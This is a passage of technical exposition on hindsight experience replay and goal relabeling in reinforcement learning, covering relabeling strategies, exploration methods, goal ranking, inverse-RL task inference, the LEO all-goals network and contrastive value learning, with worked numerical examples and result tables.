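|---|---|---|
| Final | Last state of the rollout | 0110 |
| Future | Random later state of the same rollout | 1010, 0010 or 0110 |
| Episode | Random state of the same rollout | Any of those, or an earlier state such as 1000 |
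| Random | Random state from all of training so far | Any string that the agent has visited |

The last three strategies sample $k$ goals for each transition. With $k = 4$, the buffer holds four relabeled copies for every original, so 80% of its contents are relabeled. Many later implementations store only the original transition and replace its goal 80% of the time when they sample it for training.

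The final, future and episode strategies all solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of $k$, but the random strategy did not. Only the future strategy solved sliding almost perfectly, and on every task it did best with $k$ at 4 or 8. Performance fell when $k$ was above 8. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute this to the small share of original data left in the buffer, which is only 6% at $k = 16$.

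*Hindsight Experience Replay* concludes that the most useful goals are the ones the agent is about to achieve. One possible reason is that these goals give more transitions a reward of 0. In a rollout of 50 steps that never visits the same state twice, the final strategy gives a reward of 0 to 2% of relabeled transitions. The future strategy averages 9% because it picks the state immediately after the transition more often, especially near the end of the rollout, where few later states remain. The episode strategy gives about 2%, and it often picks a goal that the agent has already passed.

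### On a physical robot

Andrychowicz and colleagues also ran a pick-and-place policy on a real arm without further training, and it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. In simulation, the policy had always received the exact position of the box, but on the real robot a separate network estimated the position from a camera image. After the researchers retrained the policy in simulation with random errors added to its observations (standard deviation 1 cm), it succeeded in 5 of 5 trials.

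Ten trials are weak evidence that the second policy was better. If the two policies were equally good, three failures in ten trials would all fall to the first policy about one time in 12. The policy also didn't react to the real box once it had started. The program copied the box's estimated starting position into a simulator, ran the policy there, and sent the simulated joint angles to the arm. The trials therefore show that the simulated movements carried over to a real arm, but not that the policy could correct a mistake.

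### Hindsight policy gradients: relabeling for on-policy learners

HER requires an off-policy algorithm, but many reinforcement learning methods are on-policy. *Policy-gradient* methods run the current policy and then adjust its parameters to make the actions that preceded a reward more likely. For a goal $g$, the direction of the adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g) \sum_{t' > t} r(s_{t'}, g)\right]$$

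where $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$ is the change in the parameters that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and the inner sum is the reward that followed. If reaching the goal earns a positive reward and everything else earns 0, a failed rollout contributes nothing.

Replacing the goal would supply a reward, but the average above has to be over rollouts from a policy that is pursuing $g$. The recorded rollout came from a policy that was pursuing the commanded goal $g'$. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, correct for this with importance weights:

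$$\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g) \sum_{t' > t} \left[\prod_{k < t'} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g)}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g')}\right] r(s_{t'}, g)$$

Each reward's weight depends only on the actions before it. To see how large the weight can be, suppose a partly trained policy for the four-bit puzzle assigns probability 0.1 to flipping each correct bit and divides the rest equally among the wrong bits. In the rollout above, $g'$ is 1111, and we take 0110 as the hindsight goal $g$.

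| Transition | Probability with goal 0110 | Probability with goal 1111 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 → 1000 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 1000 → 1010 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1010 → 0010 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0010 → 0110 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 |

The product is about 3.7, so the agent would have produced this sequence of flips about 3.7 times as often if it had been told to reach 0110. The reward for reaching 0110 is therefore multiplied by 3.7. Goals that the rollout never achieved have a reward of 0, so the program needs weights only for the achieved ones. In early tests this estimate made learning unstable, probably because the products varied too much. Rauber and colleagues therefore divided each weight by the sum of the weights across the batch, which is the usual remedy.

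The tests used bit flipping with 8 and 16 bits, always starting from all zeros. The reward for reaching the goal was the number of remaining steps plus one, so a perfect agent would average roughly 5 with 8 bits and 9 with 16. The table gives the average return over all of training, so both faster learning and a better final policy raise it. Each figure is the mean of 20 runs.

| Bits | Rollouts per update | Ordinary policy gradient | With hindsight |
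|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.81 | 4.60 |
| 8 | 16 | 3.44 | 4.72 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.00 | 7.11 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.00 | 7.39 |

With 8 bits there are only 256 strings, so the ordinary method eventually found the goals by chance and learned good policies. With 16 bits there are 65,536 strings, and it never did better than chance. When Rauber and colleagues removed the importance weights, the results depended more on settings such as the learning rate. They found the same in a maze of four rooms.

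Neither method was better on every task. DQN with HER learned as fast as hindsight policy gradients with 8 bits and slightly slower with 16. DQN with HER did much better in the four-room maze and in *Ms. Pac-Man*, but it failed completely at pushing a block, which hindsight policy gradients learned. Rauber and colleagues expect that more tuning would have fixed this, since Andrychowicz and colleagues had succeeded with DDPG on a similar task. Hindsight policy gradients, the on-policy method, also need more computation for each rollout because they calculate weights for every achieved goal. Rauber and colleagues therefore used only three achieved goals per rollout in the pushing and *Ms. Pac-Man* tests with 16 rollouts per update.

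### Why relabeling acts as a curriculum

A *curriculum* is a sequence of tasks that starts with easy ones. HER produces something similar without anyone designing it. When an untrained arm knocks a box 3 cm to the left, the hindsight goal is 3 cm away, and the agent learns about short pushes. It then moves the box further and more deliberately, so later hindsight goals are further away. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that, unlike some explicit curricula, this doesn't require control over the starting states.

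The curriculum helps with the commanded goals only if skill at nearby goals carries over to them. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, express this as a bound. Let $V_{\text{practice}}$ be the agent's average value on the mix of starts and goals that it practices, and $V_{\text{command}}$ its average value on the mix that it will receive. Then

$$V_{\text{command}} \ge V_{\text{practice}} - L\,D$$

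Here $D$ is the average distance between the two mixes when we pair their members as closely as possible, and $L$ is the most the value can change per unit of distance. Suppose the agent's average value is −5 on the goals it practices, and $L$ is 1 per centimeter. If the commanded goals are 10 cm away on average, their average value is at least −15. At 60 cm, the bound is −65, which is uninformative because even an agent that never succeeds gets −50 with $\gamma = 0.98$ and the step penalty.

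### When the object never moves

The curriculum can't start if the agent never changes the achieved goal. In a reaching task, the achieved goal is the position of the gripper, which moves at every step. In a pushing task, it is the position of the box, and an untrained arm may move for all 50 steps without touching it. According to Luo, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Relay Hindsight Experience Replay*, the rewards for the commanded goal are then all −1, and the rewards for the hindsight goal are all 0 because the box is in the same place in every later state. Both sets of rewards are constant, so the agent can't learn from them which actions are better. *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) notes that many attempts can pass before the object first moves and relabeling begins to have an effect.

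These rollouts can also do harm. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that such rollouts reward the agent for leaving the block alone. That is the right behavior when the block is already at its goal, but commanded tasks hardly ever start that way. None did in the 2017 experiments, because the program discarded any start that already satisfied the goal. If these rollouts make up most of the buffer, the agent mostly practices for a situation it will rarely face.

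### Getting the agent to touch the object

One remedy is to relabel only the rollouts in which the agent affected the object. For a block on a table, the program can check whether the block moved. This check doesn't work for an air-hockey puck, which moves whether or not the robot hits it.

Chuck and colleagues instead ask whether the object would have behaved differently if the robot hadn't been there. They train a model to predict the object's next state, and they can hide any other object from the model. If hiding the robot makes the observed next state much less likely, the robot must have affected the object. The effect can also be indirect, as when the robot pushes one object into another. In simulated pushing, air hockey and kitchen tasks, this filter reduced the experience needed by up to a factor of four. Ideally, the model learns what happens without an object from recordings in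 which that object is missing, but these aren't always available.

Luo and colleagues oppose filtering out rollouts in which the object doesn't move, because these can teach the agent not to disturb an object already in place. Their method, Relay HER, keeps the data and changes how the agent explores. It splits pushing into reaching the block and then moving it. With HER, the agent quickly learns to reach the block, since the gripper always moves. After that, while the gripper is far from the block, the agent chooses at random between the reaching policy, the pushing policy and a random action. The reaching policy brings the arm to the block, where the agent can learn to push it.

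In simulated pushing, Relay HER reached 95% success after 78,000 steps, about 17 times sooner than ordinary HER. It also learned to stack three blocks, while ordinary HER didn't learn even the tasks with two objects. A real robot learned to push a wooden cylinder from scratch and succeeded in all 10 tests after 250 attempts, although it worked in an area of only 9 by 14 cm. The pushing policy has to take part in the reaching stage, because the agent never learned to push when the reaching policy alone controlled that stage, apart from random actions. The method was slightly worse than ordinary HER on one version of the sliding task, where the target is out of the arm's reach. The designer also has to specify the order of the stages.

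Romio, da Silva and Melchiades (2026), in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, add a reward for bringing the gripper to the object:

$$r = (1 - C)\, r_{\text{goal}} + C\, r_{\text{object}}$$

Each part is 0 on success and −1 otherwise, and $C$ sets the balance between them. To supply successes at reaching the object, the program takes a later position of the gripper and writes it into the record as the position of the object. It also skips rollouts in which the object barely moved. They tested this with a hierarchical method, which learns several sub-policies and a rule for choosing between them. These were the final success rates with four sub-policies:

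| Task | No relabeling | HER | HER with gripper goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0% | 100% | not needed |
| Pushing | 11% | 11% | 90% |
| Sliding | 35% | 24% | 76% |
| Pick-and-place | 7% | 13% | 42% |

For the three tasks with objects, the rates in the first two columns are probably close to what an arm would score without touching the object. Some targets are within the tolerance of the object's starting position, and the tolerance for sliding was large, at 20 cm. Ordinary HER therefore seems to have added nothing on these tasks, although it had solved them with DDPG in 2017. Romio and colleagues attribute the difference to the hierarchical method, which has to learn several policies at once. They also made the tasks easier by starting the object in the same place in every attempt of a training run.

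Their method changes the recorded state as well as the goal, which is riskier than changing the goal alone. If the box had really been where the gripper went, the gripper might have knocked it away, and the edited record would be wrong.

### When the commanded goals are far away

An agent can change its achieved goal at every step and still never get near the commanded one, as in the mazes where HER did badly compared with Sibling Rivalry. According to *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025), the underlying limit is that HER can teach an agent only about goals along the paths it took, and these cover a shrinking share of the possible goals as the world gets larger. Lyu and Sato (2024), in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, argue that HER can't fundamentally solve the sparse-reward problem because it still relies on random exploration to reach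 the task's goals. The chance of reaching a goal this way falls exponentially with distance.

Most remedies change the goals that the agent receives during training. Ordinary HER always gives the agent a goal from the task itself, whereas Ren and colleagues give it goals that it has already achieved and that lie on the way to the real ones. Their program draws a set of real goals and matches each to an achieved goal from a different rollout. The matching favors achieved goals that are close to the real goal and that the agent can already reach reliably. The agent explores from there, and the program relabels the new rollouts as usual. In simulated robot tasks, the agent needed substantially less experience than with HER alone. But the program measures closeness as straight-line distance, so it can choose poor goals when a wall is in the way, much as a distance reward can mislead an agent.

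Another method, maximum entropy gain exploration (MEGA), doesn't require measuring the distance to the real goal. From the goals the agent has already achieved, it picks the ones reached least often for the agent to pursue, which gradually expands the explored region. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a related method that picks goals where the agent's predictions are least certain. These methods explore in every direction, and the number of places to visit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, a region 10 cells wide in each dimension has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six.

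Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, add a sense of direction. The agent trains several value networks. Let $V$ be their average estimate and $\sigma$ their disagreement. From the goals achieved so far, the program commands the one with the highest score:

$$\alpha\,\big[V(s_0, g) + \beta\,\sigma(s_0, g)\big] + (1 - \alpha)\,\big[V(g, g^*) + \beta\,\sigma(g, g^*)\big]$$

where $s_0$ is the start and $g^*$ is the target. The first bracket favors goals that the agent can reach but hasn't mastered, and the second favors goals from which the target seems close. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, and suppose there are three candidates:

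| Candidate goal | $V(s_0, g)$ | $\sigma(s_0, g)$ | $V(g, g^*)$ | $\sigma(g, g^*)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | −5 | 1 | −45 | 2 | −23.5 |
| Far out, towards the target | −20 | 6 | −25 | 8 | −15.5 |
| Far out, away from the target | −20 | 6 | −48 | 2 | −30 |

The program commands the second goal. Once the agent reaches it, the agent acts at random for the rest of the attempt, which may take it somewhere new. The program adjusts $\alpha$ during training so that the agent achieves about half of its commanded goals.

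Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DISCOVER with HER, MEGA and other ways of choosing goals. DISCOVER learned fastest in point mazes, in mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, and in moving a cube with an arm. In random mazes with more than three dimensions, the undirected methods never reached a 10% success rate within 50 million steps, while DISCOVER exceeded 10% in up to six dimensions. In the arm task, HER did better than some of the undirected methods, probably because those methods explored parts of the space irrelevant to the target.

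The second bracket requires estimating the distance to a target the agent has never reached, so it depends on how well the value networks generalize. If their estimates are wrong, the agent can head in the wrong direction. The disagreement term reduces this risk because the agent still considers directions where the estimates are uncertain, but training several networks takes more computation.

Lyu and Sato create extra training examples by reversing rollouts. In a maze where the agent can undo every step, a move from one cell to the next also shows how to go back. The program swaps the two states, works out the action that would reverse the move, and uses an earlier state of the rollout as the goal. In the four-bit puzzle, flipping the same bit again undoes a flip, so a rollout from 0000 to 0110 also shows how to get from 0110 to 0000. When they combined this method with MEGA's way of choosing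 goals, learning became faster and more stable in several mazes, especially symmetrical ones. The method requires a rule for reversing actions, and no such rule exists for a puck that the robot has already hit out of reach.

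## Choosing which goals to relabel with

None of the four original strategies of hindsight experience replay (HER) accounts for how useful a goal is. The final strategy always uses the last state of the rollout, while the future, episode and random strategies pick states at random. A rollout of 50 steps contains 1,275 ways to pair a transition with a later state. Training on each pair takes computation, and the network learns almost nothing new from many of them. A program can try to pick the most useful pairs, or it can use a method that learns about every goal at once with little computation.

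### Ranking goals by prediction error

Luu and Yoo (2021), in *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment*, keep the future strategy but favor goals for which the network's estimates are furthest off. They measure this by the *temporal-difference error* $\delta$, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If $\delta_{ji}$ is the error for transition $j$ when later state $i$ supplies the goal, the program picks that pair with probability

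$$P(j, i) = \frac{|\delta_{ji}|^\alpha}{\sum_{j', i'} |\delta_{j'i'}|^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all pairs are equally likely. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the value used for most tasks, three pairs with errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 have probabilities of about 10%, 27% and 62%. Before picking a pair, the program picks a rollout in a similar way, using the average error of the rollout's pairs.

Picking some pairs more often than others biases the value estimates, so the program applies importance weights. With full correction, a pair picked twice as often as it would be under uniform sampling counts half as much each time. The correction is partial at first and becomes full by the end of training.

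Luu and Yoo compared this with HER and three other ways of ranking old data on the simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives the average number of environment steps to reach a given success rate, and the final success rate on sliding, over five runs.

| Method | Pick-and-place, 95% | Pushing, 95% | Sliding, 45% | Sliding, final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER, no ranking | 1,180,000 | 925,000 | 665,000 | 41% |
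| Favor transitions with large errors | 625,000 | 515,000 | 710,000 | 48% |
| Favor rollouts that give the object more energy | 340,000 | 225,000 | 930,000 | 49% |
| Favor rollouts with rarely achieved goals | 790,000 | 370,000 | 755,000 | 45% |
| Favor rollouts and goals with large errors | 335,000 | 190,000 | 545,000 | 57% |

Training with the last method took about four times as long as with plain HER, which cancels most of the benefit of the saving in steps if the simulator is fast. The method is more worthwhile on a physical robot, where each step takes longer. Ranking by the object's energy worked nearly as well on pick-and-place and ran about three times faster.

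In another test, ranking goals mattered more than ranking rollouts for pushing, but less for pick-and-place. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because plain HER succeeded in only 32% of pushing attempts in that test, compared with 93% in the main results after what should have been the same amount of training.

### Inferring which task a rollout served best

These methods need a state that achieves a goal, and many tasks have no such state. Suppose a designer wants a robot that can run, jump or save energy in whatever proportion a person asks for. No single state achieves "speed matters twice as much as energy", so the program can't copy a goal from the rollout. It can instead work out which task the rollout would have been a good attempt at. This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behavior.

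The obvious rule is to compute the rollout's return on each task and choose the highest. To see why this fails, take three rollouts and two tasks, where running happens to pay more than jumping:

| Rollout | Return for running | Return for jumping | Rank for running | Rank for jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1st | 3rd |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2nd | 1st |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 3rd | 2nd |

All three rollouts have their highest return on running, so the program would label all of them as running, including the best jump. The agent would get no relabeled examples of jumping. If the program compared ranks instead, it would assign rollout 1 to running and the other two to jumping.

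Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, use ranks in this way. For each new rollout $\tau$, their program draws a set of random candidate tasks. For each candidate $z$, it computes the share of $N$ recent rollouts that $\tau$ equals or beats:

$$\hat P(\tau, z) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[ R(\tau \mid z) \ge R(\tau_i \mid z) \big]$$

Here $R(\tau \mid z)$ is the return of $\tau$ on task $z$, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The program relabels the rollout with the task that has the highest share.

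Ties can be a problem, especially with sparse rewards. If no rollout has reached a certain goal, all of them have the same return for it, so they all get a perfect score. Li and colleagues break ties with the *advantage*, which is the rollout's return minus the current policy's expected return on that task. An unreached goal has an advantage of about 0 if the value estimates are accurate, while a goal that the rollout reached unusually well has a positive advantage.

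The second rule uses the advantage alone. If the current policy averages 10 on running and 2 on jumping, rollout 1 has advantages of 2 and −1, rollout 2 has 0 and 2, and rollout 3 has −1 and 0. This gives the same assignments as ranking but requires much less computation. With 100 candidate tasks, 500 earlier rollouts and 50 steps per rollout, ranking takes about 2.5 million reward calculations for each new rollout if the program computes every reward from scratch. Computing the advantages takes 5,000, plus 100 value estimates.

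### Normalizing the rewards

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, derive a rule from probability theory. They assume that an expert at task $z$ would produce a rollout with a probability that grows exponentially with its return, apart from the randomness of the environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a given rollout belongs to each task:

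$$p(z \mid \tau) \propto p(z)\, \exp\big( R(\tau \mid z) - \log Z(z) \big)$$

Here $p(z)$ is how common task $z$ is. The normalizer $Z(z)$ is large if high returns are easy to get on that task, so a high return there counts for less. In practice, the program estimates $Z$ by averaging $e^R$ over a batch of recorded data.

For the three rollouts above, $\log Z$ is about 11.07 for running and 3.07 for jumping. If the two tasks are equally common, the probabilities are:

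| Rollout | Running, not normalized | Running, normalized | Jumping, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 12% | 88% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 27% | 73% |

The program draws a task at random with these probabilities, so an ambiguous rollout like the third sometimes serves as an example of running too.

HER's "final" strategy is a special case in which the reward is 0 if the trajectory ends at the goal and minus infinity otherwise. Under this reward, every goal except the final state has probability 0.

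Normalizing subtracts a number from each task's returns, but it doesn't put them on the same scale. Suppose the returns for running were ten times as large (120, 100 and 90), and a fourth rollout scored 114 for running and 1 for jumping. It would be the second-best run and tied for the worst jump, but its normalized scores would be about −4.6 for running and −1.8 for jumping, so the program would usually label it a jump. This is consistent with the theory, in which larger rewards imply an expert who hardly ever falls short. If the scale is arbitrary, comparing ranks is safer. Eysenbach and colleagues tested the normalizer by adding a constant to one task's reward. Without normalization, too many rollouts got that task's label and the policy was poor, while the normalized version was unaffected. They didn't test rewards of different scales in that experiment.

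They also prove that relabeling by this rule never moves the data further from what ideal policies would produce. The proof requires the exact normalizer and covers only the data, so it doesn't guarantee that a network will learn faster.

### What inference adds to HER

Eysenbach and colleagues also have a version for single transitions, which replaces the rollout's return with the estimated Q-value and can pick goals that the rollout never reached. In one example, two recorded paths cross on a grid, one from A to B and the other from C to D. The final strategy uses B as the goal for every step of the first path. But the first steps from A are also good steps towards D, because the agent could turn at the crossing. Their method adds D as a goal for those steps. With these labels, Q-learning learned to reach all the goals, while with the final strategy it reached only some of them. Because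 the method depends on estimated Q-values, poor estimates early in training can give poor labels.

This version learned at least as fast as the final strategy, the future strategy and random goals on six simulated goal-reaching tasks, including a four-legged robot and two robot arms. It was the only method that made progress on versions of two tasks with much rarer rewards. It also beat random relabeling on three sets of more general tasks, such as walking with different weights on speed, height and effort.

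Li and colleagues used five simulated environments, most with detailed rather than sparse rewards. Both of their rules learned faster and reached higher final returns than no relabeling or random tasks. Ranking sometimes needed only a fifth as much experience. They could compare with HER in only two environments, where the agent had to reach a point, avoid an obstacle and limit its effort. HER did worse in both, but it wasn't designed for these tasks. It can replace the target point, but has no rule for replacing the obstacle or the weight on effort. If the agent took a curved path, ranking placed an imaginary obstacle inside the curve, where a straight path would have hit it, so the detour became a good example of avoiding an obstacle.

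To check the labels directly, Li and colleagues recorded 1,000 rollouts from a trained policy and tried to recover the weight each task put on saving energy. Ranking recovered the weights closely, with some noise. Using the advantage was slightly more precise, except when the weight was large, probably because the value estimates were too rough. Choosing the task with the highest raw return did poorly.

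The two studies disagree about random relabeling. Li and colleagues found it clearly worse than choosing goals carefully. Eysenbach and colleagues found it competitive once they had tuned the number of updates per step, and on some tasks it beat HER's "final" strategy. Experience relabeled with random goals mostly shows failures, but an agent also has to learn which actions don't lead to a goal.

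All these methods assume the agent knows its task. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) studies agents that have to infer their task from experience. In this setting, a whole batch of data must be relabeled with the same task.

### Learning about every goal at once

Matthews and colleagues avoid the choice altogether. Their all-goals network, LEO (Learning Everything all at Once), takes only the state and outputs a table with one row per goal and one column per action. To act, the agent looks up the row for the commanded goal. To learn from a transition, the program computes the reward for every goal and reduces the errors in all the rows together:

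$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{g} \Big( r_g + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g) - Q(s, a, g) \Big)^2$$

This update treats the commanded goal like any other goal. When the corridor robot moves from C to D, for example, the row for D gets a reward of 1. The other four rows each get a reward of 0 plus the discounted value of the best next action for their own goal.

The network produces the whole table in a single pass, which is why learning about all 512 goals in Craftax was only 34% slower than learning about one. Copying each transition for every goal had 264 times lower throughput, so Matthews and colleagues didn't train an agent that way. We therefore can't tell from their results how well an ordinary network would do if it could learn about every goal.

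The updates use data very different from what a policy for most of the goals would produce, and at first this often made the estimates grow without limit. Restricting the estimates to between 0 and 1, the range of possible returns in this game, fixed the problem.

### Why it can hurt on easy goals

LEO did worse on some easy goals, probably because it has to spread its capacity over the whole table. An ordinary network receives the goal at the start, so it can use all its layers for that one goal.

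Matthews and colleagues therefore train both kinds of network on the same experience, a method they call Dual LEO. In one version, the agent chooses actions by a weighted average of the two estimates:

$$0.3\, Q_{\text{LEO}} + 0.7\, Q_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Suppose the agent has never reached a hard goal when trying to, but has reached it by accident. LEO might estimate 0.4 for the right action and 0.2 for a wrong one, while the ordinary network still estimates 0 for both. The weighted averages are 0.12 and 0.06, so the agent takes the right action. Once this leads to success, the ordinary network can learn from that example, and its larger weight lets it correct LEO's rougher estimates.

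LEO learned early to reach the goal of holding exactly one piece of coal, but never did it well. The ordinary network never learned it alone, but became good at it when paired with LEO. A second version trains a policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common on-policy method, and also pushes the policy towards the action that LEO rates highest.

The results depended on the number of goals. With the 136 goals of Craftax-Classic, PPO did well by learning only about commanded goals, and LEO alone did worse than Q-learning with HER. Dual LEO with PPO was best by a small margin. In the full game, PPO and Q-learning both did poorly, and HER helped only slightly. LEO did much better, and Dual LEO with PPO did far better than every other method. The best form of HER in these tests relabeled each stretch of experience with one achieved goal and one random goal, which again suggests that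 failures are worth learning from.

These are some of the success rates for Dual LEO with the weighted average, after a billion steps:

| Goal | Craftax-Classic, 136 goals | Full Craftax, 512 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Have exactly one piece of wood | 100% | 100% |
| Have a stone pickaxe | 91% | 87% |
| Have exactly one piece of coal | 98% | 57% |
| Have exactly three pieces of coal | 86% | 7% |
| Have a zombie on the left | 99% | 67% |
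| Have an iron pickaxe | 0% | 0% |

The average across all goals is about 75% in Craftax-Classic and just under 20% in the full game, which has many goals the agent never achieved.

In tests with random subsets of the full game's goals, PPO got steadily worse as the number of goals grew, while LEO's success rate stopped falling at about 150 goals. But agents got better at making a stone pickaxe when they had more goals, probably because some of the extra goals were steps toward it.

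If checking 512 goals for every transition takes too much compute, the program can update only a random subset of the rows. Dual LEO did about as well with 60% of the rows as with all of them, but LEO alone got gradually worse as the share of rows fell.

LEO needs a finite list of goals. For a robot that can go to any point in a maze, Matthews and colleagues replaced the points with a grid of goals. The method beat HER in a small maze and roughly matched it in a larger one. But the number of goals in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this works only when there are few dimensions. With continuous actions, the policy also needs a separate calculation for each goal, which cut throughput by about 70%.

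### Inventing a success by editing the state

The methods so far change the goal or task but not the recorded states. 2HER, by Romio and colleagues, also edits the states, using gripper positions as virtual object positions.

The virtual positions outperformed ordinary HER whether the hierarchical learner had two, four or eight sub-policies. Success rates rose from 11% to 88–90% for pushing, from 24–35% to 76–84% for sliding, and from 8–13% to 33–42% for pick-and-place. A second hierarchical learner also improved, reaching 66–87% on pushing but at most 29% on pick-and-place.

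The virtual positions may not account for all of this. The method also rewards the agent for bringing the gripper to the object in unedited transitions, and no test uses that reward on its own. Success rates fell at first because the arm learned to touch the object before it could control it, and often knocked the object away from the target. The program uses many replacement goals per transition early in training and fewer later, because too many can make learning unstable.

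### A rule of choice

HER's future strategy is a good default for goals that are positions or other measurable states. It works with infinitely many goals and needs only a few extra reward calculations per transition. Ranking the goals by error is worth adding when experience is scarcer than computation. If only part of the state matters, and which part matters varies, the program can relabel with the goal sets of Vélez García and colleagues.

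For a fixed list of goals, the choice of method depends mostly on how many there are. With a hundred or so fairly easy goals, a simple method may do almost as well as LEO. With several hundred, and a test for each that takes little compute, Dual LEO has the best results so far. When the tests take a lot of compute, updating about half of the rows is a reasonable start.

Inference suits tasks that trade off several quantities. Ranks are the safest choice if the rewards have different scales and take little compute to recompute for old rollouts. If recomputing them takes a lot of compute, using the advantage requires far fewer calculations, but it relies on good value estimates. Normalization works well for tasks whose rewards already share a meaningful scale.

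Using virtual object positions is a last resort for an agent that rarely touches the object. It is safest when the agent is learning to approach an object that stays still, because an edited record can contain movements that the real object would never make.

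## Learning a policy from relabeled data

Relabeling produces examples of success, and there are three main ways to learn a policy from them. Bellman updates estimate the value of the best route to each goal. Classification estimates how likely the agent is to be at a goal later, given what it does now. Imitation copies the actions that led to each achieved goal.

These approaches can produce different policies from the same recordings. Suppose a robot is at a fork where the left route reaches goal $g$ in 5 steps and the right route reaches it in 9. Four recorded rollouts start at the fork and reach $g$, one by the left route and three by the right.

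### Bellman updates over long routes

With the arrival reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is worth $0.9^4 = 0.656$ and going right is worth $0.9^8 = 0.430$. These values don't depend on how many rollouts took each route, so a robot trained with Bellman updates goes left.

As in the corridor of five rooms, the value of reaching the goal spreads backward one step at a time. If a relabeled rollout reaches its goal after 1,000 steps, the estimated value of the first action stays at 0 until updates have carried the goal's value back through every transition in between.

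Errors spread the same way, because each update aims at a target that contains another estimate. The targets tend to be too high, since the maximum in the Bellman equation favors actions whose values the network overestimates. If every update adds an error of $b$, the total error $T$ steps from the goal is

$$b\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $b = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 0.10 at 10 steps and 0.63 at 100 steps. The true value at 100 steps is only 0.37.

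An agent that learns *offline*, from fixed recordings, can't try an overrated action and find out that it is bad. Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning (GCIQL) therefore uses only recorded actions. It replaces the maximum with a lopsided average that penalizes low estimates more than high ones. If two equally common actions have values of 0 and 1, and the penalty for a low estimate is nine times as large, this average is 0.9.

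Another remedy is to use the recorded rewards for the next $n$ steps before relying on an estimate. This makes the chain of estimates $n$ times shorter, but the values partly reflect what the recorded agent did instead of the best it could have done. *Monte Carlo* learning uses no estimates in its targets. For a hindsight goal $k$ steps later in the rollout, the target is $\gamma^k$, where $k$ includes every step of any detour the agent took.

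*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on very long offline tasks from OGBench, keeping most other settings the same. In a maze where a simulated humanoid may need 3,000 steps, one-step Bellman updates succeeded in 3% of attempts and Monte Carlo learning in 79%. Monte Carlo learning also did better on two puzzles where a robot arm presses buttons, succeeding in 47% of attempts versus 19% on the smaller puzzle and 37% versus 13% on the larger. Using $n$-step updates could work about as well as Monte Carlo learning or better, but the best $n$ varied from task to task.

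### The Q-function as a probability

Classification avoids chains of estimates by treating the Q-function as a probability. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward proportional to the chance of being at the goal after the next step:

$$r_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, p(s' = g \mid s, a)$$

The Q-function is the expected discounted sum of these rewards:

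$$Q^\pi(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-\gamma)\, p(s_{t+1} = g \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Averaging $p(s_{t+1} = g \mid s_t, a_t)$ over all the states and actions possible at step $t$ gives the overall chance of being at $g$ one step later. Writing $k$ for $t+1$, we get

$$Q^\pi(s,a,g) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}\, P^\pi(s_k = g \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a)$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$ sum to 1. If the robot stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, they are the probabilities of stopping at each step $k$, and $Q$ is the probability that the robot is at $g$ when it stops. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that passes through $g$ at step 5 and moves on has a value of $0.1 \times 0.9^4 = 0.066$. If it stays at $g$ from step 5 onwards, the value is 0.656. The reward is the occupancy reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$. When states are continuous,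 $Q$ is a probability density.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

The program doesn't need to know $p$ or compute this reward, because a classifier can estimate the probability from recorded rollouts. In *contrastive reinforcement learning*, training works as follows:

1. Draw a state $s$ and action $a$ from a recorded rollout.
2. Draw a *positive* $g^+$, the state $k$ steps later in the same rollout, where $k$ has the probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$.
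3. Draw a *negative* $g^-$, a random state from all the recordings.
4. Train a score $f$ to tell them apart. One network turns $(s,a)$ into a list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and the score is the sum of the products of matching numbers.
5. Train the policy to choose actions with high scores for the goal it receives.

Step 4 maximizes the average of

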